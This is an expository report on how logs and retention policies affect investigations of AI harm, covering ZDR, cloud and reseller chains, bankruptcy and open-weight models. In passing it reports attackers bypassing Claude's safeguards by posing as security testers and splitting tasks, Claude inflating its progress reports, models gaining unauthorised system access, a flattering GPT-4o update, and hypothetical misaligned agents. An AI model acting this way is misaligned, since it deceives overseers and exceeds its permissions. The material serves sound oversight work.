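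In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether zero data retention (ZDR) was still safe for their strongest models. Both accepted that checking each request separately was no longer enough. Anthropic responded in June by making retention compulsory, which many regulated customers found hard to accept. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which uses automated systems to look for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

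Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said the dispute was about who holds the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. He also warned that OpenAI's system was not a forensic record and that OpenAI had not presented it as one, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

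Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets eligible customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send flags directly to the customer, without requiring an Anthropic employee to review them. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system reached public beta in November.

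Customer-held storage is clearly better for an investigator than ordinary ZDR, because somebody has the text. It works well when the customer is the victim, but a customer who is the suspect controls the evidence. If a file is missing, the developer may have little more than an alert with which to challenge the customer. Customer-held storage also makes it harder to study a fault in the model. If the same version has sent money to strangers while working for 20 different companies, the developer may have to ask 20 legal departments for the records.

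### What a stored record leaves out

Even a complete copy of the traffic may not include the model's reasoning. OpenAI describes its abuse logs as containing content "such as prompts and responses", plus data derived from it, such as classifier results. Anthropic defines conversation content as the customer's prompts and Claude's outputs. Neither description mentions hidden reasoning, so an investigator should ask for it explicitly. The customer can't reliably supply it, because developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

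Much of the evidence of an agent's tool use is held outside the developer's logs. Several of Claude's tools, including those for running commands, editing files and operating a computer, run on the customer's machine, so Anthropic receives only the results that the customer's software returns. When an agent uses a tool run by a third company, that company's retention policy applies. Records held by others can help an investigator. Anthropic notes that website publishers may log the pages its fetching tool requests, so a hostile site's records might independently show when the agent visited.

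Another gap arises because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In a long job, software removes old material or replaces it with a summary. Anthropic, for example, offers a feature that clears earlier tool results and reasoning. Suppose the invoice agent read a note on Monday that the supplier's bank details had not changed, and the software cleared the note before the agent paid on Tuesday. Someone reading the full conversation would think the agent had ignored the note, when it no longer had it. To avoid this mistake, a log has to include the exact text the model received at each step.

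Account details can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that some misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. In such cases, the developer's log correctly identifies the account that sent the requests, but the account holder knows nothing about them.

### Will the log still exist?

A simple calculation shows how much the retention period matters. The figures in it are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that harm comes to light after a random delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. Some cases surface within hours, while a few take most of a year. If the developer keeps every log for r days and the mean delay is m days, the chance that the log still exists when someone discovers the harm is

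1 − e^(−r/m).

With r = 30 and m = 60, this is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. With r = 180, it is 95%.

Now suppose the developer keeps everything for 30 days, but a classifier immediately flags half of the harmful cases, and the developer keeps flagged records for two years. Nearly all the flagged records survive, as do 39% of the others, for a total of about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 39%, or 70%. This achieves more than half of the improvement of a 180-day log while storing much less text.

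This policy works less well for new kinds of harmful behaviour, because a classifier flags what its makers trained it to recognise. Suppose one harmful case in ten involves a new kind of behaviour that the classifier never flags, but it flags enough of the familiar cases to catch half of all harmful cases. The average is still 70%, but it combines about 73% for the familiar cases with 39% for the new ones.

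New behaviour may also take longer to notice, because nobody is looking for it. The last column of this table gives the results for a mean delay of 180 days.

| Policy | Mean delay of 60 days | Mean delay of 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 39% | 15% |
| Everything for 180 days | 95% | 63% |
| Everything for 30 days, and a flagged half for two years | 70% | 57% |
| The same policy, for behaviour the classifier always misses | 39% | 15% |

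The missing logs also distort the developer's picture of what goes wrong. In the example with a 60-day delay, new behaviour makes up 10% of harmful cases but under 6% of those with a surviving log. If the delay for new behaviour is 180 days, that share falls to just over 2%. Someone who studied only the surviving logs would overestimate the classifier's performance and think new harmful behaviour was rarer than it is.

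Keeping everything for longer would fix this but greatly reduce privacy, while keeping a random sample would fix part of it. Under one of its retention arrangements, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content for automated review. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 requests, a 1% sample of ten million requests should contain about ten examples. That may be enough to discover and study the fault, though the sample would have only a 1% chance of including the bookkeeper's own request.

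A developer that stores all traffic for even 30 days, rather than only flagged text, can write a new classifier when it learns about a new pattern of harm and run it on the past month's traffic. It could find other victims that way, including some who have not noticed the harm yet.

In some settings, the exponential assumption overstates how often a short log would still contain the relevant record, because it makes discovery most likely on the first day. Many firms find errors only when they close their accounts. If the £9,000 payment fell on a random day of a 91-day quarter and nobody checked until the end, a 30-day log would still contain it in 33% of cases, and a 180-day log in all of them. Victims also need time to work out whom to ask. With a 60-day mean delay, if ten days pass between noticing the harm and reaching the developer, the 30-day figure drops from 39% to 28%, while the 180-day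 figure drops only from 95% to 94%.

### Misuse that developers found in their own logs

In November 2025, Anthropic published an investigation into a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it. The attackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them.

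Anthropic could see how the attackers had divided the work, and it estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. It could also see that the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as staff of a security company doing authorised tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. A system that kept only requests that looked alarming on their own might have thrown away most of this evidence.

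The investigation also showed why a model's account of its own actions needs checking. Claude's progress reports sometimes listed passwords that did not work or described public information as a secret discovery, so an investigator who used them to count break-ins would have counted too many. The victims' systems are better evidence of what the attackers took.

The prompts alone also could not prove who was typing. Anthropic was confident in its attribution, but it did not publish the conversations or technical details that would have let outsiders test it. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic's reading of its own logs. The Hugging Face inquiry reduced this problem by letting outsiders see the transcripts.

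Anthropic's logs had a similar limit in a case it reported in August 2025. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to help write the ransom demands, so Anthropic could see how much the criminal asked for. But a payment would appear in the logs only if the criminal mentioned it or used Claude to collect it.

Retention was also least likely to be the problem in these cases. Developers mostly publish investigations of misuse that their monitoring caught, often while it was still going on and the logs were fresh. They cannot publish cases where the first complaint arrived after the text had been deleted, so the published record is a poor guide to how often 30 days is too short. It also contains far more about criminals than about misaligned models, though that may be changing. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had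 gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later announced plans for an independent review with METR.

### Keeping retired models for replay

A log can also remain available after the model that produced it is retired. Developers retire old models to free chips for newer ones, and after that nobody outside the company can replay an incident. How soon a model is retired varies. In late 2026, OpenAI's API documentation still listed dated versions of GPT-4.1 and o3 from April 2025, so a customer who had kept its own inputs could test them on the same version well over a year later.

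Developers can keep a model's weights after retiring it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models that it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic's reasons included research on past models and the models' possible interests, but preserving the weights also helps investigators.

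A developer can easily afford to keep a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which costs less than $100 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping the model ready for customers costs far more because it occupies expensive chips around the clock. An investigation needs those chips for only a few days, so a developer can leave the weights in storage and load them on request.

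An exact replay requires the system prompt, scaffolding and settings used at the time, as well as the model, and the developer may have changed these several times. Unless the developer archived each version by date, an investigator can run the model to see what it does but can't show how the product behaved at the time. Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models also doesn't give outsiders a right to run them.

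When a developer shuts down a whole service, customers may lose their stored outputs along with the model. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on September 24, 2026. Before then, customers had 48 hours to download a generated video, and OpenAI kept a copy for another 30 days to monitor for abuse. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that these periods do not guarantee access after the shutdown.

A preserved model is also of limited use if the inputs have been deleted. An investigator who arrives in month four could load the exact version that paid the stranger, but would have to guess what the email that prompted the payment said. The developer has the weights, but under ZDR the accounting program's maker may have the only copy of that email, so the investigator would need both companies to cooperate to replay the payment.

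## Records when the model is resold or built into other software

Only the maker of the bookkeeper's accounting program stood between the developer and the user. Many products involve several companies, and each usually knows only its direct customers. Suppose a patient in the United States asks the assistant in her clinic's app whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The assistant tells her it is safe, and ten days later she is in the hospital with internal bleeding. The clinic rents the app from a software company, which uses one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock.

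### One question, several logs

The clinic's system files the question under the patient's name. The software company's servers add her medication list and the app's standing instructions, then send the combined text to Bedrock. If the software company logs the request, it probably does so under the clinic's account and a patient number. AWS receives the request under the software company's account and says it does not share prompts or outputs with model developers, so Anthropic has no record of what the patient asked.

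| Party | What it can log | Whose name is on the record | What it passes up the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The question and answer on her screen | Her own | The question, under her login |
| Clinic | The conversation and her medical record | The patient's | The question, medication list and patient number |
| Software company | The full prompt, the answer, the model's name and the request's code | The clinic's, with a patient number | The full prompt, under its own account |
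| AWS | The time, account and model; for some models, the text | The software company's | No prompts or outputs |
| Anthropic | Nothing about this question | Nobody's | – |

The software company's log is the most useful of these, because it can show whether the medication list included the blood thinner when it reached the model. The clinic can't tell this from the chat history, and the patient probably doesn't know the software company exists.

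How much text AWS keeps depends on the model. For Claude Opus 4.8, it keeps none, even if the customer chooses a setting that would allow it. Claude Fable 5.2 falls under the 30-day rule, and AWS rejects requests for it from customers whose settings forbid retention. There are also temporary exemptions. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some makers of products built on Claude may offer zero data retention for the Fable models to their own business customers, so a clinic's choice could determine whether AWS has a copy.

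The copy may also be in an unexpected region. AWS customers choose a retention setting separately for each region, and when AWS processes a request in another region, it stores the text there. Someone who searched only the software company's home region could wrongly conclude that AWS had kept nothing. Even without the text, AWS's general audit service, CloudTrail, can list calls to Bedrock with the time, account and model, and customers can look back 90 days by default. Those records would confirm that the software company called a particular model at 10:42.

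### What the cloud platforms share with developers

The large platforms have different rules, and one platform can have different rules for two models in the same catalogue. This was the position in their documentation in 2026:

| Service | Who looks for abuse | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No prompts or outputs |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No prompts or outputs |
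| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | All prompts and outputs, because Anthropic runs the service |
| Other developers' most capable models on Google Cloud | Google and the developer | Automated checks of logged traffic; for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers must share the data with Anthropic |
| Google's own models on Google Cloud | Google | Google is the developer |

On Bedrock, an old setting could mislead an investigator. Some customers still have a retention mode called "provider_data_share", which dates from the weeks when Fable 5 customers had to let AWS send their text to Anthropic. AWS now treats it like the newer mode for review by AWS staff. An investigator who found the old setting in the software company's account might spend weeks asking Anthropic for text that Anthropic never received.

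Google's logging depends partly on the type of contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days if the customer accepted the standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, so a hospital group with such an agreement may leave fewer records with Google than a two-person start-up on the standard terms. For the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google logs all traffic for up to 30 days, although customers can apply for zero data retention.

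Microsoft lets approved customers turn off the storage of text for human review. The customer can then see "ContentLogging" set to false in its account, and an investigator should ask for that value early. Microsoft says that when storage is on, its reviewers retrieve individual requests by request ID and can see only text that its monitoring has linked to possible abuse. They probably couldn't see a mistaken answer about ibuprofen.

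Some customers choose a channel because the developer sees less of it. A consultant quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that a large Dutch bank did not allow use of Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the service handled data. Anthropic ran the service, and there was no European data zone. The bank has a good privacy reason, but Anthropic would be less able to help if something went wrong.

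### What routing services keep

A routing service forwards requests to many model hosts, so a software company can switch hosts without rewriting its code. OpenRouter, one such service, stores metadata for every request, such as its length in tokens and the response time. It stores the text if the customer opts in or if the content may show child sexual abuse. For some models, OpenRouter or the host may also keep text to prevent abuse. Customers who let OpenRouter use their text to improve its product get a 1% discount.

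Customers can't have OpenRouter delete their activity logs, so a dishonest customer can't erase the evidence that a request took place. The text of the exchange is harder to find because each host behind the router has its own retention policy, and two identical requests sent a minute apart may go to different hosts. If the software company did not record which host answered, it may have to ask several.

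### Correlation identifiers

A request identifier is a correlation identifier that marks a single request. Each response from Claude in Foundry, for example, comes with two, one called "request-id" and one added by Azure's system. Anthropic asks customers to quote both when they contact support, so that staff can find the request in both companies' systems. The identifiers are in the response header, which software reads but users never see, so a software company that saves only the model's answer loses them.

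A user identifier links requests from the same person. OpenAI lets its customers send a "safety identifier" with each request and advises them to make it by hashing the user's email address or username. A hash function always turns the same text into the same code, but nobody can reverse the code to recover the text. If the clinic's software company had sent OpenAI hashed email addresses, an investigator with the patient's email address could compute her code and ask OpenAI to search for it.

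Hashing an email address gives the patient limited protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The software company can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation. Connecting the code to the patient then requires the key, so nobody can do it if the key is lost.

Anthropic has a more detailed system that also covers authorised resale. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a company that builds on the Claude API can register a profile for an individual end user or for a company to which it resells access. The profile can contain a name, a country, a hashed email address and the date the customer opened its account. The company then attaches the profile's code to its requests. All of these details are optional and Anthropic does not verify them, so a reseller can leave them blank or make them up.

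#### What breaks without one

OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them. If a customer of OpenRouter sends no user identifier, companies further up the chain see all its requests under a single account-level identity. Cloudflare, which runs a similar gateway, groups requests without a user identifier under one anonymous identifier in its usage reports. A developer that received the clinic app's traffic in this form could not tell whether 300 questions about overdoses came from one patient or 300 different patients.

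The lack of an identifier can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and, usually after seven days, can cut off its access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can block the one user instead. Without them, one person asking about nerve agents through the clinic's app could leave every clinic without its assistant.

Without a request identifier, an investigator has to search by time. If the software company sends 200,000 requests a day, about 140 arrive in an average minute, and the two companies' clocks may differ by more than a minute. Token counts could narrow the search, and the text would identify the request if both companies had kept it. But investigators often match logs this way because the text is missing.

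An identifier can also change before it reaches the developer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a router that sends the same code to whichever host handles the request, in the field each developer's models use. OpenRouter instead combines the customer's code with its own hashed identity and never forwards the original. This is better for privacy, but the investigator then needs OpenRouter's help to match a code in the developer's log to the software company's patient number.

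Small technical differences cause similar problems. OpenAI accepts codes of up to 128 characters for image requests, while one of Vercel's interfaces shortens any code over 64. A customer that sent image requests directly to OpenAI and chats through Vercel could leave two different codes for the same person. OpenAI also does not carry codes over from one of its APIs to another, so a programmer who adds a voice feature to the clinic's app has to remember to send the code there too.

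### The odds of tracing the whole chain

To get from the patient to the cause of the bad answer, an investigator may need four links. The clinic matches her name to a patient number, the software company matches the number to a request, AWS matches the request to a model version, and Anthropic matches the version to its training and change history. Suppose each company still has its link with probability 0.8, and that the losses are independent. The probability that all four links survive is

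0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41,

or 41%. If the software company also uses a router, there is a fifth link, and the figure falls to 33%. These probabilities are illustrative, as nobody has published measurements of how often real chains survive.

In another 41% of cases, exactly one of the four links is missing (4 × 0.2 × 0.8³), and one spare copy would often be enough to complete the investigation. If two companies store each link and lose their copies independently, a link survives with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the whole chain with probability 0.96⁴, or 85%. Companies can get much of this benefit by storing the codes used by their neighbours in the chain, which take up almost no space and don't reveal what the patient asked.

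Many companies delete their logs after the same 30 days, so their losses are not independent. If all four companies always lost their links together, the whole chain would survive 80% of the time and nothing would survive the other 20%. If the losses were independent, all four links would disappear in only 0.16% of cases. Matching retention periods therefore make a complete record more likely, but they also make a total loss much more likely.

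The investigator also does not always need the whole chain. The first two links are both intact 64% of the time, and they lead to the full prompt in the software company's log, if it kept one. The prompt shows whether the blood thinner was mentioned to the model. If it was, the links to AWS and Anthropic matter more, because the same version may be giving the same advice through other companies' apps.

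### What contracts require

A contract could require each company to keep its part of the records, but the cloud platforms' terms are mostly about abuse of their services. If AWS detects a possible violation, it can ask the customer for information about its use of Bedrock and suspend the customer if it doesn't answer. It sends these questions to the email address on the account, which in a small company may belong to a former employee. Google may also ask a customer to explain flagged prompts and can suspend it if the problem continues. These powers amount to a limited right of audit, but a company without logs can truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

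The terms also apply only to the direct customer. Before a company can use the most capable models from other developers on Google Cloud, someone with authority to bind it must accept an addendum about logging and monitoring. The clinic and the patient are not parties to that agreement. They learn about the logging only if the software company tells them, and any duty on the clinic to keep its own records must come from another contract or from the law.

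Usage policies set stricter requirements for products that give medical advice. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review such advice before it reaches a consumer, and requires the product to disclose that it uses AI. If the clinic's app was covered, a nurse or doctor should have reviewed the answer about ibuprofen before the user saw it. A record of who approved the answer and when would be excellent evidence of that review, but the review can happen without anyone recording it.

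Health privacy contracts impose the strongest duties to notify others, but these duties cover breaches of patient data, so wrong advice about a drug does not trigger them. In the United States, a clinic's suppliers must report such breaches to the clinic, and their subcontractors must accept the same restrictions. The contracts also generally require suppliers to return or destroy patient data when the contract ends, if feasible. A clinic that cancels the app after an accident could cause the software company to destroy the best evidence, so it should ask for a copy of the log before giving notice.

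### When the named customer is not the user

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict resale and the use of their models to build competitors, which gives some buyers a reason to hide who they are. Resellers open accounts under false names, pool them and sell access to people the developer would refuse. The developer may then have a complete log of an account's activity under the name of someone who never used the model.

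Pooled accounts can also supply data for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a business. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts were spread over Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms, so no single host could see all of the activity.

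Anthropic identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and information from industry partners. Such evidence can link accounts that look separate, and much of it remains useful after the conversations are gone. It works best against large operations with repeated behavior. If one customer of the same reseller used Claude to write a single threatening letter, there would be no pattern to find, and only the reseller could identify who had paid for the request.

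Checking identities when customers sign up makes false accounts harder to create. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API, a few months after Microsoft's researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through it. An analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) compared the new check to the "know your customer" rules that financial companies use against money laundering. The two may share a weakness. A developer can verify a company that then sells its access to strangers, just as a bank can verify an account holder without knowing whose money passes through the account.

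### When a company in the chain fails

Records can also be left with no one responsible for them when a company goes bankrupt. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it, as Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Its stored conversations were possible evidence in such lawsuits, but they were also intimate records of people's lives and an asset that creditors could sell.

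Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's user chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the service will keep running and user data will move to the buyer. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

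This exception prevents children's conversations from being sold. But the lawsuits that drew attention to Character.AI concerned minors, so the excluded data may include some of the most important evidence. It stays with a bankrupt company, which will eventually have no staff to search it and no money to store it. Someone other than the buyer needs to hold it until the court cases end, with no right to use it for anything else. Adult users' chats will survive, but they will be held by a company those users did not choose.

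Character.AI had its users' accounts and conversations in one place, whereas the clinic's records are split between the clinic, its software company and AWS. If the software company failed, the clinic would still have the patient's name and AWS might still have the request, but the patient number that connects them could disappear with the company's database. The clinic can protect itself by downloading a list every month that matches its patients to their requests.

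### How the US tracks medical devices

Under US rules for medical devices, a company that has to track its devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a complete set of its tracking records if it closes down. If it stops distributing a device but stays in business, it remains responsible for the tracking until another company takes over that duty in writing. No comparable rule applies to a company that resells an AI model.

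The FDA can order tracking for devices such as mechanical heart valves, whose failure could kill a patient. Each distributor tells the maker when it received a device and from whom. The hospital that implants the valve reports the patient's name and contact details, the implant date and the doctors involved. When the FDA asks, the maker has three working days to report the location of devices that have not yet reached a patient, and ten to identify the patients who have one. The maker keeps the records for the device's useful life and checks its tracking system every six months for the first three years, then yearly.

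Even this system loses track of some patients, because they can refuse to let the hospital pass on their names, or they move, change doctors or die without anyone telling the maker. If 3% of patients drop out of contact each year, only 74% can still be reached after ten years. The rules allow for this by requiring makers to record which information is missing and why. AI companies could easily do the same. With a log entry such as "text not stored, ZDR customer", an investigator wouldn't have to wonder whether someone deleted the text after the accident.

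Other parts of device tracking would have to change for a model. A heart valve's serial number leads to one patient, while a single model version may answer millions of people in a day. The developer could warn these people without having all their names. If Anthropic found that one version gave dangerous advice about blood thinners, it could tell AWS, which could tell every customer that had used that version. A customer that sells software to clinics could then tell the clinics, and they could tell their patients. Each company would need only a list of which customers used which version, and when. Anthropic could correct the model for everyone at once, but patients who had already followed the advice would still need the warning.

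Device makers can also count the devices they have lost track of. A maker that shipped 10,000 valves and can account for 9,400 knows that 600 are missing. A company that hosts a model and charges for each request can do something similar by comparing its logs with its bills. This stops working once customers have the weights, because they can copy the model without the developer knowing how many copies exist.

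## Open-weight releases and the records that remain

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot log how people use them, because running the model doesn't involve the developer. The weights are files of numbers that a program uses to turn a prompt into an answer. That program runs on a computer that belongs to the user or to a company the user pays. If the bookkeeper's firm had run its invoice agent this way, the developer would not have known that the firm existed.

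The developer could publish the weights with its own program for running them and have that program report each use. But the weights work just as well in other programs, many of them open source, so a user can delete any reporting code or block the connection. Similarly, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable the safety filters that some developers release with a model. A developer could in theory train an agent to send reports through whatever tools its user gives it. That would be spyware, and users who discovered it could cut off the tools or train the agent to stop reporting.

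Some users choose open weights to avoid dealing with a developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A government can run them on a classified network with no internet connection, and it doesn't have to negotiate a usage policy with OpenAI.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier to monitoring but offers no method for overcoming it. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops with over 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers for the report. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

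Because developers can't retract an open-weight model, faulty versions stay in use. When OpenAI found that its GPT-4o update flattered users, it put everyone back on the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI published a corrected version, only some users would install it, and an investigator would have to find out which version each user had.

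### Ways to restore contact

A gated download makes people identify themselves before they get the files. On Hugging Face, for instance, a publisher can require users to log in and share their username and email address. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* goes further, suggesting that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Either way, the developer has a record of who downloaded the weights from that page and when, but not of what they did with them.

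Any approved user can also pass the files on. If each of 5,000 users has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With 20 users, it is 2%. Gating can therefore work for a few partners under contract, but a large registration scheme mostly collects the names of people who follow rules, such as students and researchers, because someone with a reason to hide can wait for an ungated copy.

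Telemetry, meaning automatic reports from software to its maker, is less trouble for users. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, sends its makers anonymous technical data by default, such as the type of chip, but no prompts. Users can turn this off with one setting. Such data could help estimate how many machines still run a faulty version. It would rarely help find a wrongdoer, and telemetry that included prompts would expose the private documents of everyone who left it on.

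A developer can keep full logs if it offers only hosted access and never publishes the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and organisations must register to use them. Hosted-only access excludes people who need to work offline or study a model's internals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, by itself, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Weights are files people can copy instantly, so the paper compares them to encryption software and proposes controls on AI chips instead. For record-keeping, the argument is strongest when a refused customer can download a model that is nearly as good. If the hosted model is much better, the customer has to either accept logging or use a weaker model.

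Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises such as split deployment, in which the user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The user's machine has to contact the server for every step of an answer, so the developer could at least record when and how much someone used the model. But this constant contact slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the server's part if it is small. Another option is to publish encrypted weights that work only with inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which are at least ten thousand times smaller than the largest models.

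#### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer offers limited or hosted access first and publishes the weights later, so it has ordinary logs of the early use. Z.AI did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.AI also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which can help show what defenders already knew when the weights came out.

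The delay burdens nobody very much, but two weeks is short. Suppose again that harm takes 60 days on average to come to light. If incidents are spread evenly over a trial of T days and the mean delay is m days, the share that someone notices before the trial ends is

1 − (1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m).

With T = 14 and m = 60, this is about 11%. Security partners who are looking for problems should do much better, but they may not use the model for ordinary work such as paying invoices.

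Attackers can also avoid the trial by waiting for the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could let people fine-tune the model on its servers during the trial. Attackers would have little reason to disguise harmful training data, because the developer would allow it in order to observe realistic misuse. That may be true of careless attackers, but a careful one has even less reason to take part when the weights will be available soon.

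The model may appear in early logs under a different name. A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms before Z.AI confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash and released the weights. Searching logs from that period for "GLM" would miss it, so developers should keep a list of their models' temporary names.

### Records that survive a release

Even without contact with users, several parties can keep useful records:

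| Record | Who can keep it | What it can help establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes and version history | Developer, download platform, anyone with a copy | Whether a copy matches a published version | What anyone did with it |
| Training and evaluation documents | Developer | Whether the fault existed, or the developer knew of it, before release | The effect of later changes |
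| Unreleased checkpoints | Developer | When in training the fault appeared | The effect of later changes |
| Download records | Download platform; developer, if it gates access | Who took a copy from that page | Copies passed on |
| Prompts and outputs | Company hosting the model, or whoever runs it | What happened in a particular case | Use on other machines |
| Descriptions of derivatives | People who make them, download platform | The parent model and the changes | Private or undeclared derivatives |

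A file hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one of the model's numbers changes the code. If the accounting program's maker had logged the hash of its weights, an investigator could compare it with the developer's published list years later. A match would show that the maker had used the original weights. If nothing matched, someone had changed the files, perhaps only by compressing them, and the investigator would need the changed copy itself. Hugging Face also shows when a publisher replaced files, but the publisher can delete the page, so developers should store the list elsewhere too.

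Developers' documents often contain little detail. Casper and colleagues examined what developers had written about the ten most-downloaded model families of 2025, looking for five kinds of safety measure that matter for open weights. The documents for six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it to cause harm. None of the documents mentioned staged release or a way to trace copies. Casper and colleagues note that developers may have taken measures they did not write about. But an investigator trying to learn whether a fault was present at release can't rely on engineers to remember an unpublished test.

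Smaller publishers often disclose even less. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models name their training datasets in their metadata. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) analyses 500 model cards, the pages that describe models, and concludes that they need to be combined with usage policies and licences. EU law exempts some open models from part of its documentation duties, so their publishers may have little reason to disclose more.

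Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. An investigator could run a series of them on the same invoice email to see when the model began to obey hidden instructions, and then look at what it was learning at that point. Twenty checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up 40 terabytes, which costs less than $2,000 a month to store at the price used earlier. The developer has to guard them well, because early ones may lack the safety training of the released version.

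If the police already have a suspect, a dated download can support other evidence, but download records are little help in finding a suspect. Suppose people download a model 3 million times a month, and someone discovers a crime three months after it took place. Even if the platform had a name for each of those 9 million downloads, the list would be far too long to search for a culprit. The culprit also might not be on it, since they could have copied the files from a friend.

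Hosting companies have much better records because they receive the prompts. But a customer can rent only the chips and install the model themselves. The company then knows who paid and when the machines were running, but it normally doesn't see the prompts and may not know which model the customer ran.

### Indirect signals

In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend three sources of information about misuse for developers who can no longer see their models' users: abuse of similar models that companies host, technical monitoring of derivatives on public platforms, and warnings that organisations share with one another. They acknowledge that these sources do not fully replace the lost visibility, but expect them to reveal types of misuse that a developer could otherwise miss.

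Each of these sources is biased. People who misuse a hosted model have accepted the risk of being seen, so they may differ from those who download one to avoid that risk. Public platforms show only the derivatives that people chose to share. Shared warnings depend on victims noticing the harm and knowing that AI was involved. A developer could use all three sources to decide what to fix in its next model, but they would probably not help anyone trace the bookkeeper's £9,000.

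Tse and colleagues expect the platforms that distribute and host models to take over much of the oversight, including checks on users' identities. These platforms already hold some records, but Casper and colleagues note that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their own content rules. A skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which less skilled people can then run as is. A platform that removes such a model should keep a copy of the files and the uploader's details, because deleting them would destroy evidence.

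The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Even if they are right about the risk, open release makes loss of control harder to investigate. If copies of a misaligned agent acted in the same strange way at 20 companies, a developer that hosted the agent might notice the pattern. If the companies ran downloaded copies instead, each would see only one odd event and might attribute it to chance.

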